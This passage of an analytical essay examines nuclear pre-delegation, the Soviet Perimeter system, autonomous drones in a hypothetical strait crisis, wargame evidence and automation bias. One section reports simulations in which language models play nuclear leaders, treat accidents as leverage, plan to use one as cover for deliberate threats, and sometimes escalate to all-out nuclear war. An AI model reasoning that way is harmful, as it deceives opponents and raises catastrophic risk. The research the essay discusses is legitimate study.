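Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told Hines in December 1992 that a system already in place would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button. He said that light, radioactivity and blast pressure together would trigger it. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

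Nine months later Surikov contradicted Korobushin, who had told Hines that the system existed. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, apparently while Akhromeev was head of the General Staff, and it "was never realized".

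*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that the other testimony was also divided. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped developing them as "too dangerous and unreliable". Several other interviewees said the automatic trigger was in service, for use only in crises. Two Western specialists, Steven Zaloga and Bruce Blair, also concluded that the system became operational with an automatic trigger.

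The evidence that an automatic trigger was rejected looks somewhat stronger. Surikov claimed to have designed the trigger, so he had little reason to invent its rejection. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* also concludes that it was rejected and gives a plausible motive. Under the original plan, leaders could activate the system early, and it would fire unless they sent a stop order in time. Officials worried that they might be unable to stop it. But the records of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews are summaries from notes, made years after the events, so they cannot settle the matter.

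Thompson thinks Perimeter made the world safer. A leader who sees missiles on radar may have about ten minutes to choose between launching on a possible false alarm and losing the chance to retaliate. If somebody else can retaliate after his death, he can wait. On this view, the system was meant to restrain the Soviet leaders more than to frighten the Americans.

His argument is reasonable in theory, but Soviet practice supports it less. Korobushin said that the command system's main purpose was to launch as soon as officers confirmed an attack, and he was proud that an order could travel from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds. So Moscow kept its plans to launch on warning after it built Perimeter. Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less tempting, but no public evidence shows that it changed a leader's decision.

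### Pakistan's early-use threat

Pakistan faces a larger Indian army and threatens to use nuclear weapons early if that army breaks through. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls this posture asymmetric escalation. It requires weapons ready for use at short notice, and short-range missiles may have to move close to the fighting. Commanders there could lose contact with the capital, or lose the missiles to an Indian advance, so Pakistan has a strong reason to give them launch authority in wartime. Its government says control remains centralised, and outsiders do not know what orders it would give in a war.

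Narang argued in 2010 that this posture had deterred India from large conventional attacks but had also increased the risk of unintended nuclear use. This is some evidence that looser control over weapons can discourage a stronger rival. But it is hard to separate the effect of possible delegation from the effect of the nuclear weapons themselves, and India has attacked Pakistan on a limited scale since then, most extensively in May 2025. Horowitz suggests that Pakistan and North Korea might also find automation more tempting than other nuclear states do, because they may see their forces as more vulnerable, but he offers no evidence that either has automated its nuclear command.

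### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build an automatic system of its own. According to *Strangelove redux* (Field 2019), they argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and AI left a president too little time to respond to an attack. Under their proposal, an AI system with predetermined responses would detect the attack, decide what to do and direct the forces. They also listed other options, including stronger second-strike forces, a policy of preemption, and placing nuclear weapons near rivals' borders to push them into arms control talks.

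The proposed American system would have assessed incoming threats for itself and might have launched before anything had exploded, whereas Perimeter's sensors waited for nuclear explosions. It would therefore have been faster, but it would have lacked the main safety benefit that Thompson claims for Perimeter, which is that leaders do not have to launch before they have proof of an attack.

Critics pointed to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly reported a false alarm when his warning system showed five incoming missiles on 26 September 1983. Nobody can be sure that an AI system would have made the same decision. Keeping a person to supervise the AI might not help, because people tend to trust machines too much. Field describes a study in which pilots said they would not believe an automated warning of an engine fire without other evidence. In simulations they believed it anyway,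 and afterwards they remembered supporting evidence that had never existed.

Horowitz added that no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the system entirely on simulated ones. AI has improved greatly since 2019 and may now need fewer examples, but nobody could check its accuracy against a real attack. He also thought the United States had little need for such a system, because it could retaliate even after a slow decision. Lowther and McGiffin answered that a second strike comes only after an enemy has struck. They are right that retaliation saves nobody from the first attack, but an automatic launch would not stop missiles already in flight either.

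### Whether delegation makes A less willing to strike

B might delegate because A hopes to win by silencing B's leaders. Suppose A would gain 5 if it destroyed B's command centre and B could not respond, but would lose 100 if B responded with nuclear weapons. A should attack only if it thinks the chance of a response is below about 4.8 percent. If B's command system has a 10 percent chance of surviving, A should already hold back, and delegation adds no deterrence. If the chance is only 2 percent, delegation could change A's decision.

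Delegation can do more to deter A when B's response would be conventional. If A would lose only 10 from it, A should attack whenever the chance of a response is below one in three. B's captains and battery commanders could then make an important difference by being ready to fight without orders, provided their weapons survived the attack.

In the strait, though, most of B's danger comes from A's machines. A drone that mistakes jamming for an attack will respond as programmed, regardless of what authority B has given its generals. B's pre-delegation can lower the waiting risk, R, only if A's government responds by withdrawing the drones or restricting their orders, but A fielded them precisely because it could not fully control them.

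Local defence is a partial exception. A captain with authority to shoot down an approaching drone might save his ship and stop the crisis from growing. Eisenhower's government made a similar distinction, and the National Security Archive notes that presidents allowed the almost automatic use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers while trying to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. But in the strait, quick shooting could also lead A's command software to classify it as the start of a general assault.

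### Two forces that may fire by mistake

If B pre-delegates, its forces could also start a catastrophe. Suppose A's forces and B's newly delegated forces each have a 5 percent chance of starting one during the crisis. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither side does is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent. Pre-delegation therefore nearly doubles the total chance of catastrophe, from 5 percent to 9.75 percent.

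The risks are unlikely to be independent, because each side's forces monitor the other's. Suppose each side also has a 20 percent chance of a small error, such as a warning shot at the wrong ship, which leaders could normally contain. If each such error has a one in four chance of setting off the other side's forces, each side adds another route to catastrophe, with a 5 percent chance. Treating the four routes as independent gives a total risk of about 18.5 percent. The added risk comes from how the two sides' machines react to each other, since neither side's have become less reliable.

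The total could also be lower than 9.75 percent. If the only events that could fool either side's sensors were ones that fooled both, such as a solar storm, both would fail together and the total would be 5 percent. But both forces might then fire at the same moment, which would be harder to stop.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, a set of invented scenarios for a 2025 workshop, includes one in which errors by rival algorithms escalate towards catastrophe before people can intervene. The scenario illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how likely it is.

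With the stakes used earlier, where B's position is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of 20, holding firm against an R of 10 percent was worth −1.10 to B. If delegation adds an independent risk of 5 percent and leaves R unchanged, the value falls to about −2.05. Delegation would have to reduce R to about 5.3 percent to break even. Conceding would still be better than holding firm even if R fell to zero, because the added 5 percent alone exceeds 4.8 percent, the most B should accept. If delegation added only 1 percent, holding firm would be better than conceding only if R fell below about 3.8 percent.

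### Telling A, and taking the authority back

Pre-delegation orders can deter A only if A knows about them, but both superpowers kept theirs secret. The first published references to Eisenhower's instructions appeared only in the early 1980s. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allies who learned of them would try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Moscow did not tell its own arms negotiators about Perimeter. Raz asked why anyone would hide a deterrent, and Thompson replied that the Americans might have found a way to disable or trick it if they had known about it.

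B would face the same problem if it tried to prove that its commanders had authority to fire. During the Cold War, the United States sent a safer message by letting Moscow know that it kept a command post in the air at all times. This showed that someone could always order retaliation, without revealing who held what authority.

Changes during a crisis are also easy to misread. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* warns that moving forces to high alert can look like preparation for an attack. If B delegated authority while dispersing its missiles, A would see the missiles move but would not know what orders their commanders had. A might then decide it had to act first.

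B also needs to be able to take the authority back if A withdraws. Eisenhower's instructions ended a commander's authority once he could reach the president, and Soviet leaders could leave Perimeter off outside a crisis. But a leader has to send the cancellation over the same command system whose failure justified the delegation. If that system is down, officers may keep fighting after their government has made a settlement, just as A's drones might.

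The choice of weapon affects how late a leader can change his mind. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* reproduces orders that required the commander to warn crews of retaliatory aircraft and other manned forces that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch. B could therefore reduce the danger by delegating authority over ships and aircraft but not over missiles, although that might frighten A less.

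### Why governments hold on to control

Most governments have good reasons not to answer A in this way. Horowitz argues that militaries want weapons that work and want full control over those that can cause mass destruction. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 because he liked having a "man in the loop". States that trust their second-strike capability have even less reason to delegate, because their forces can wait for orders and still retaliate.

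Soviet practice often favoured control too. Podvig (2025) writes in *False alarms and incidents* that the weapons industry rather than the army stored the warheads in the first decade of the Soviet nuclear programme. Releasing them apparently required a joint decision by political and military leaders. Korobushin also told Hines and colleagues that if an enemy army was about to overrun the missile silos, the standard procedure was to blow up the missiles instead of firing them. His account weakens the claim that commanders who are about to lose their weapons must use them.

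B could also protect its command system without delegating authority. Moscow planned to put command posts in the air and on trains during a crisis, and it started building a reserve centre deep inside a mountain. These measures address the fear of losing the leadership while keeping the decision with a few people. They do less for a government that fears being too slow, because a protected leader still needs time to think.

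The preference for control is not universal. Horowitz makes a large exception for Russia, which says it is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead. Some wargame teams have also delegated or automated when facing fast-moving threats. Horowitz also notes that autocratic leaders often distrust their own officers, who might turn their weapons on the regime. If B had such a government, it might prefer to delegate to machines. It would then lose the human doubt that made Eisenhower's arrangement less dangerous than an automatic one.

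## What wargames show about early attack and delegation

Wargames give the closest evidence about whether a government in B's position would attack early or delegate. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a game that 580 people played in 115 teams. The game had no AI forces, but some teams had a way to disable their rival's nuclear command system, and some had reason to fear for their own. The results therefore help show whether that ability or that fear makes people attack early.

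### The Gray Region game

Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State. In the first scenario, its neighbour, Other State, stirs up an uprising in a border area called the Gray Region, declares the area its own and says it will defend the area by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The two countries are otherwise equally strong. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan and chose from a list of sixteen actions. The players then explained their reasoning in individual surveys.

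The researchers randomly assigned teams to have a cyber exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit was a way of breaking into Other State's NC3. The handout said that it would very probably work and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. It was fairly covert, and the access might disappear at any time. The handout told teams with the vulnerability, in nearly the same words, that Other State had the same kind of access to their own NC3.

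The wargames tested competing predictions about how technology leads to nuclear war. Much of the earlier literature predicted that the "use it or lose it" problem would push governments with vulnerable command systems to strike first. Other scholars thought that uncertainty would make governments cautious, or that the main danger was governments' misplaced confidence in their own cyber weapons.

| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
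|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario: put nuclear forces on alert | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| First scenario: used the exploit | 45% | About half as many | – | – |
| Second scenario: used the exploit | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| Second scenario: used nuclear weapons | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and most relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations. In the second, 85 percent of teams chose air attacks and 81 percent put nuclear forces on alert, but only 9 percent used nuclear weapons. One player who pushed for a nuclear attack reported being overruled and impeached by the rest of the team.

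If the four groups were about the same size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, the chance of that happening would be less than 1 in 500. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is only about three teams, so it could easily be luck.

### Opportunity and fear

The results went against the prediction that fear leads to preemption. Teams with only a vulnerability never used nuclear weapons, and in the second scenario they were the least likely to put them on alert. In that group, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some of this restraint came from doubt about whether their weapons would work, as players explained that Other State might already have compromised their command system.

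The exploit had a much larger effect. Many players called it less escalatory than the alternatives, mainly because they thought it was covert and hard to trace. In the terms used for the strait, they believed that the strike risk, F, was low. Their behaviour is the best available evidence that a government will use a disabling attack if it thinks it can do so covertly. The British survey experiments did not include that option.

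Fear of a nuclear attack still played a part. In both scenarios, players most often said they used the exploit to limit Other State's ability to launch one. The exploit-only teams had the same tool throughout, yet the share using it rose from 45 to 82 percent once Other State had invaded and was considering nuclear use. Part of the increase came from teams that had been saving the exploit for later, but the greater danger probably explains much of the rest.

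A team's own vulnerability could discourage or encourage an attack. In the first scenario, it seems to have deterred some teams from using the exploit, perhaps because they feared retaliation in kind. In the second, teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability used the exploit slightly more often than teams with the exploit alone, and many of them said they felt pressure to do so because their own command system was exposed. Fear seems to have restrained teams without a good way to attack, while giving some teams that had one an extra reason to use it.

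This fits the earlier calculation, in which B attacks only if F is low, however large the waiting risk, R, becomes. Making A's drones more frightening may deter a rival that has no good way to disable them, but a rival with a cyber weapon it trusts is likely to use it.

The attacks also tended to grow. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans for destroying or disabling Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyber exploit, nineteen combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned attacks without it. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay had predicted something like this, because a secret way into a rival's network may not last, which gives its owner a reason to send in other forces while it works. B might likewise start by jamming A's drones and then decide to bomb the data centre while the drones are jammed, in which case an estimate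 of F that covers only the jamming would be too low.

Schneider and colleagues think the players were overconfident. A little over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans for the second scenario, and many of these teams made it central to their strategy despite having no information about what such a weapon could do. This is better evidence of overconfidence than the players' belief that the exploit would work, which is weak evidence because the handout gave the exploit a high probability of success.

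### Giving up control

Fear had a clearer effect on who would control the weapons. Schneider and colleagues report that many teams responded to a vulnerability by pre-delegating or automating nuclear launch. They don't say how many, so we can't tell from the game how common this choice would be.

The reported examples of delegation are extreme. In the first, less intense scenario, one team with both the exploit and the vulnerability authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. A team with only the vulnerability planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate without further orders if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

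Unlike Eisenhower and the Soviet leaders, both teams planned to tell their rival about the delegation. They hoped that an enemy would see little point in cutting off a command centre if the missiles could be launched without its orders. Horowitz would expect their choice from states that doubt their second strike. It may also undo some of the restraint that the vulnerability had produced. If players held back because they doubted that their weapons would fire, delegation would remove that doubt.

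The game never tested an attack on NC3 against a rival that had ordered nuclear retaliation for one. In the second scenario, between 82 and 92 percent of the teams with an exploit attacked the rival's NC3, choosing the exploit because it seemed less likely to escalate. At least one team in the first scenario had ordered nuclear retaliation for that kind of attack. If one rival in ten had given such an order and its forces carried it out, 8 or 9 percent of the crises in which a team had an exploit would end in nuclear retaliation. That is close to the share of teams that chose nuclear use themselves, which was 9 percent.

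In the strait, B would have the same reason to delegate only if A's forces threatened B's ability to give orders, for example by attacking radars or communications. A swarm that could sink B's patrol ships but not reach its command system would give B a weaker reason. The game therefore supports the idea that people pre-delegate when their command system is threatened, but it provides little evidence that they delegate simply because a rival's machines are unpredictable.

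### Where the game differs from the strait

Schneider and colleagues designed the exploit as a worst case. They acknowledge that a single attack probably could not disable a whole nuclear command system unless the system was highly centralised and had few backups. They reasoned that if such a powerful weapon had no effect on players, a realistic one would have none either. The exploit did affect players, so the 82 and 92 percent figures are better read as showing how people act with a very powerful cyber weapon than how they would act with an ordinary one.

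Schneider (2026) has since argued that the structure of a network largely determines whether attacking it is feasible. She thinks highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while entangled and complex networks make inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely. A could face both risks if a single data centre assigned its forces' targets and shared networks with its nuclear forces.

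No live opponent reacted to the players' decisions, and the organisers did not tell teams what their actions had achieved, including whether an exploit had worked. This made the groups easy to compare but removed a risk that real leaders would have to consider. Some teams did hold the exploit back because they feared nuclear retaliation or unintended effects, and more might have done so if an opponent had responded.

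The target was also easier to understand than A's drones. Other State's forces needed orders to launch nuclear weapons, so cutting off its NC3 would stop them, whereas A's drones might carry on without orders. The players also faced a government that had invaded their country, while B may face machines that their own government would like to restrain but can't. B would have less hope of deterring the machines, but more hope that A's leaders would accept losing some of them without retaliating. The game cannot show which difference would matter more.

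### Games with autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes an earlier game that did include autonomous weapons. The game was set in a future confrontation in East Asia between countries with advanced AI and autonomous systems. Players sometimes switched their systems to autonomous mode to show resolve, which is close to what A is doing. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation.

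Reiter expects real leaders to avoid this kind of risk, and the game is only weak evidence against him because players lose nothing if their machines start a war. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that a rival wants to calm things down. If so, B might withdraw its ships without A's drones recognising the concession. A single exploratory game can show that this could happen, but not how likely it is.

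More recent games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution suggest that people are reluctant to give up control. Schneider, who directs its wargaming programme, has run games on AI and escalation for several years. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, *Vox* journalist Keating (2026) describes taking part in one. His group, made up of political staffers and China specialists, played senior Chinese commanders advising Xi Jinping during a standoff over Taiwan. They had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area and fire at threats faster than a person could. The system had been 95 percent accurate in trials but was untested in combat.

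The group switched the system on but required a person to give the final order to fire. Keating reports that every group in the game made the same choice and kept to it however dangerous the crisis became, despite assurances that the system was reliable. In the game's script, the system then malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing several people.

Their caution made sense even if the system performed as advertised. If 95 percent accuracy means one wrong classification in twenty, and the errors are independent, a system that classifies twenty contacts has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one wrong. But the script also shows the limits of their choice, since a setting that requires human approval protects nobody if the software can fire without it.

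These players chose differently from the teams in the Gray Region game that automated nuclear launch, perhaps because the two groups feared different things. The vulnerable teams thought they might lose the ability to respond at all, while the players in the Taiwan game had a working command system and would have gained only speed. People may be willing to delegate to preserve their ability to respond, but not to save a few seconds. This is a guess from two very different games, and Keating's article is one player's account, not a set of results from Hoover. The American response to the malfunction was also scripted, so it is not evidence of how a real rival would react.

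### Accidents between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Both sides moved at the same time.

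Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose any nuclear-level action, even a warning, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the simulation would replace it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental, and its opponent saw the action and had to guess the intention. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games.

The models often treated their own accidents as useful. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that it could take advantage of this. Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure its territorial gains. Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the opponent would read both as parts of one strategy. In another game, however, Claude's reasoning included the concern that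 an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

Leys expected governments to blame technical faults in order to calm a crisis. These models could explain their accidents in public statements, but in the examples Payne quotes, their reasoning was about gaining an advantage rather than calming the crisis. If A's leaders reasoned this way after a drone sank one of B's ships, they might let B think the attack was deliberate, or claim that a deliberate attack was a fault. B could then rely less on anything A said, and even a true explanation might not stop B from striking.

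Opponents seldom backed down. They de-escalated 25 percent of the time after nuclear-level actions, and 18 or 14 percent of the time after the actual use of tactical nuclear weapons, depending on which of Payne's two counts one uses. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to where they had started, and they did this only 45 times.

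The simulation reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme actions. In one of those two, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, labelled "controlled", and an accident moved its action up three steps to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Earlier in a crisis, three extra steps might turn a protest into sanctions. The same fault rate in A's machines would therefore become more dangerous as the fighting escalated, and B's initial estimate of R could soon be too low.

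Payne's accidents do not test A's strategy directly, because both sides faced them and neither announced them as a threat. Under A's strategy, B already knows that A's forces may act on their own. B might respond more calmly to a first incident because it can believe that nobody ordered the attack, or less calmly because the incident proves that the danger is real.

One scenario came closer to testing preemption. Under the instructions given to each model, its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, the side that struck first would probably survive, and failing to act first meant certain destruction. In one game, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn, reasoning that its chance to preempt was disappearing. Claude noted that its intelligence was only moderately reliable, began by pulling its forces back and eventually won. Because the instructions favored striking first,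 Gemini's choice mostly shows that it acted on the premise it was given. Claude's doubt about the intelligence is more interesting because the scenario did little to encourage it.

### From models to leaders

The rules of Payne's games explain some of this aggression. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent and won outright if it gained enough. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count dead citizens. As in the earlier calculation, a side with little to lose in a catastrophe has little reason to concede, so the models' refusal to do so may reflect what the game rewarded. Payne suggests other explanations, such as the models' training or a belief that any concession would ruin their reputation.

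Comparisons with human players can also mislead. Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games between models, compared with 9 percent of human teams in the second Gray Region scenario. These percentages measure different things, because each human team made one decision, whereas the average game between models lasted almost sixteen turns, with two decisions in each. A player with a 9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons at every decision would do so at least once in 31 decisions about 95 percent of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, since human decisions would not be independent and the two games differed in many other respects.

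Payne cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their responses depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

Framing also mattered in Payne's games, where GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. The deadline meant that a side that was behind would soon lose for good. The models worked through the same steps in every turn, so the result does not show what happens when leaders have less time to think. Payne adds that only some scenarios had deadlines, so he could not fully separate the deadlines' effect from that of the scenarios' stories.

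In the initial version of the game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players led two nuclear-armed countries through a militarised border crisis and avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson had expected more escalation after reading Payne and others, and then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Keating also reports that researchers have prompted models to offer less escalatory options. If instructions can change the results this much, how often models escalate partly reflects the instructions they were given.

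Payne found support in the games for several of Schelling's ideas, including the use of unpredictability as a threat. But language models learn from human writing, including decades of books and articles about nuclear strategy. A model that uses an argument from Schelling may only be repeating what strategists have written, so its use of the argument is poor evidence that Schelling was right about how leaders behave.

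An article in War on the Rocks describes the data from traditional wargames as "fundamentally, human data", because players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview. Models have no careers, families or voters. Payne suggests that the taboo against nuclear use may depend partly on fear, which models do not feel. He proposes using models to explore crises cheaply, provided researchers first check where the models' reasoning matches people's. His 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and he expected newer versions to soon replace the models he used.

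Their behaviour is more relevant to governments that use similar models as advisers or in command software. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to let machines decide on nuclear launch, but that AI could still make people more likely to go to war through arms races, miscalculation and machine speed. If B's leaders asked such a model whether to concede, attack the drones or wait, its answer could influence them even if they made the decision themselves. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on how AI affects real people making hard decisions. Such a wargame about the strait would give human players an AI adviser and a live opponent, and test whether they still attack when the target can fire back without orders.

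## Lost decision time set against the deterrent gain

Teams in the Gray Region game could discuss a plan before committing to it. Leaders in the strait might have only minutes to decide, and A's drones and B's reaction to them would both shorten that time. A has to weigh the lost time against any extra chance of winning the drones give it.

### How many minutes leaders have

Decision time can be written as a subtraction:

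decision time = warning time − (detection + checking + transmission)

Warning time here runs from the start of an attack to the last moment when an order would still make a difference.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose satellites and radars need ten minutes to detect and confirm an attack, staff need five to reach and brief the president, and a launch order needs five to reach the crews and take effect. A president who wants to launch before the missile lands then has ten minutes to decide. The flight time is well established and the other figures are rough, but the result matches the roughly ten minutes Nicholas Thompson gave in his account of Perimeter. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen, but he was thinking of missiles from submarines near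 the American coast, which arrive much sooner.

Fear of an early attack brings the deadline forward. If B's leaders expect a cyber attack to cut them off from their forces after 15 minutes, the warning time in this example falls from 25 minutes to 15, and no decision time is left. Damage to sensors also reduces decision time. If one of A's drones destroys a radar and confirmation takes four minutes longer, B's leaders have six minutes to decide instead of ten.

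Pre-delegation can remove decision time altogether. If a captain may fire without asking, B's leaders have no say in that shot, and A's leaders may not hear of the clash until both sides' forces have responded to it. Permission to retaliate after an attack has landed can instead give leaders more time, as Thompson argued about Perimeter, because they no longer have to order retaliation before an attack kills them.

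At sea the times are even shorter. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre to a ship in 20 seconds, so no minister will take part in the decision to shoot it down. B's leaders can still decide how to respond once a ship has sunk, but they need a reliable account of what happened before they respond.

### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. Officers then spent about six minutes checking the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

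In 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the alarm, doubting that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. Even if he had reported an attack, his report might not have led to war, because other officers would have looked for the missiles on radar, though that check would also have taken time.

To estimate the value of the checks, suppose a crisis carries a 1 percent chance of a real attack, which the sensors would certainly detect, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Suppose also that each check exposes nine out of ten false alarms and never dismisses a real attack.

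| Checks completed before the decision | Chance that the alarm is false |
|---|---|
| None | 83 percent |
| One | 33 percent |
| Two | 5 percent |

A government that loses a few minutes of decision time may therefore go from acting on an alarm that is probably real to acting on one that is probably false, even though its sensors are no worse. Alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis because worried governments, as Schelling described them, accept weaker evidence of an attack.

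### Fear of losing quickly

Horowitz's article *When Speed Kills* (2019) looked at two features of lethal autonomous weapons that could make a crisis less stable: they may speed up fighting, and they reduce human control over choices in battle. A government that expects to lose within hours has a reason to strike first, or to let its forces respond without waiting for its orders.

In 2026 Horowitz extended the argument to nuclear weapons. He thinks the same fear could lead governments to adopt launch on warning as well as pre-delegation. Hypersonic missiles create similar pressure, but he thinks AI adds another danger because people short of time can also let it judge for them. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgments and slower, deliberate ones. People rely more on the quick kind under time pressure.

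There is already evidence that AI makes some military work much faster. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data from many sensors to help find targets. Twenty people in an army unit using it performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. People still approved the attacks, but the side under attack had less time to move or respond.

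B might want the same speed for itself. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's army hopes to use AI to act faster than its opponents (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He also warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

### Whether officers trust the machine too much

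Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, a tendency to reject a system's advice even when the advice is good. Reliable systems may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people accepted more bad advice from a consistently accurate system than from one whose accuracy varied.

Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies on 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. Each cadet looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice, sometimes wrong, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change the first answer. The researchers compared the results with those of 702 university-educated people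 aged 25 or under who had taken the same test in a nine-country survey in 2022.

In the easier rounds, where a careful look would have revealed the right answer, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of rounds and the cadets in 3.9 percent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed it when it was wrong. In rounds where it was wrong, the rates were about 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for the cadets, according to the researchers' statistical model.

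The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. But the gap between the groups remained after controlling for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the instructions said the source had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when they said it was still in testing. It hardly mattered whether the source was a person or a machine.

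This is encouraging evidence that trained people resist bad advice better than others do, though the study can't show that the training was the cause. The remaining error rate could still matter in a long crisis. If a warning system gave B's officers five wrong warnings, and they had an independent 8 percent chance of following each one, the chance that they followed at least one would be about 34 percent.

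Algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, and the cadets were no better than the public at avoiding it. They rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds, compared with 45.1 percent for the public. Some may have been confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues see the same error in the USS Vincennes disaster of 1988, which Leys had described as a case of the crew relying on the ship's computers. They say the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

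The experiment could not reproduce that stress. The cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, and nobody died if they were wrong. The experiment also tested only whether people accept bad advice, not whether they notice a threat the system has missed.

### When AI gives time back

Horowitz points out that AI could also give leaders more time to decide, by recognising a missile launch sooner. In the missile example, cutting detection and checking from ten minutes to six would raise the president's decision time from ten minutes to fourteen. A government could instead use the four minutes saved for another check, which in the table above cuts the chance of a false alarm from 33 to 5 percent.

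The extra check helps that much only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two AI systems trained on the same simulated attacks may both mistake the same cloud for a missile. Horowitz also worries that a government might trust the software so much that it cuts the number of watch officers, leaving nobody to doubt it as Petrov did. If officers instead reject correct advice as often as the cadets did, they will spend much of the time the software saves disputing its advice.

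So far the benefit is mostly prospective. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that bringing AI into nuclear operations was a lower priority for the Pentagon than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. They mention some continuing work, such as protecting NC3 from cyber attack.

Horowitz thinks the balance between harm and benefit will change as militaries gain experience. They overrate a new technology at first. They may then be disappointed and trust it too little, even as it improves, and so lose the time it could have saved. Their expectations match its performance only later. He considers the early, overconfident period the most dangerous for nuclear stability.

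In the strait, the lost decision time seems to outweigh the deterrent gain. Better warning software could give B's leaders a few more minutes to judge a missile attack, but A's strategy creates the danger in a clash between ships and drones, which the software would not slow down. It also would not help much if B expected to lose its command system before the missiles arrived.

### What A can afford

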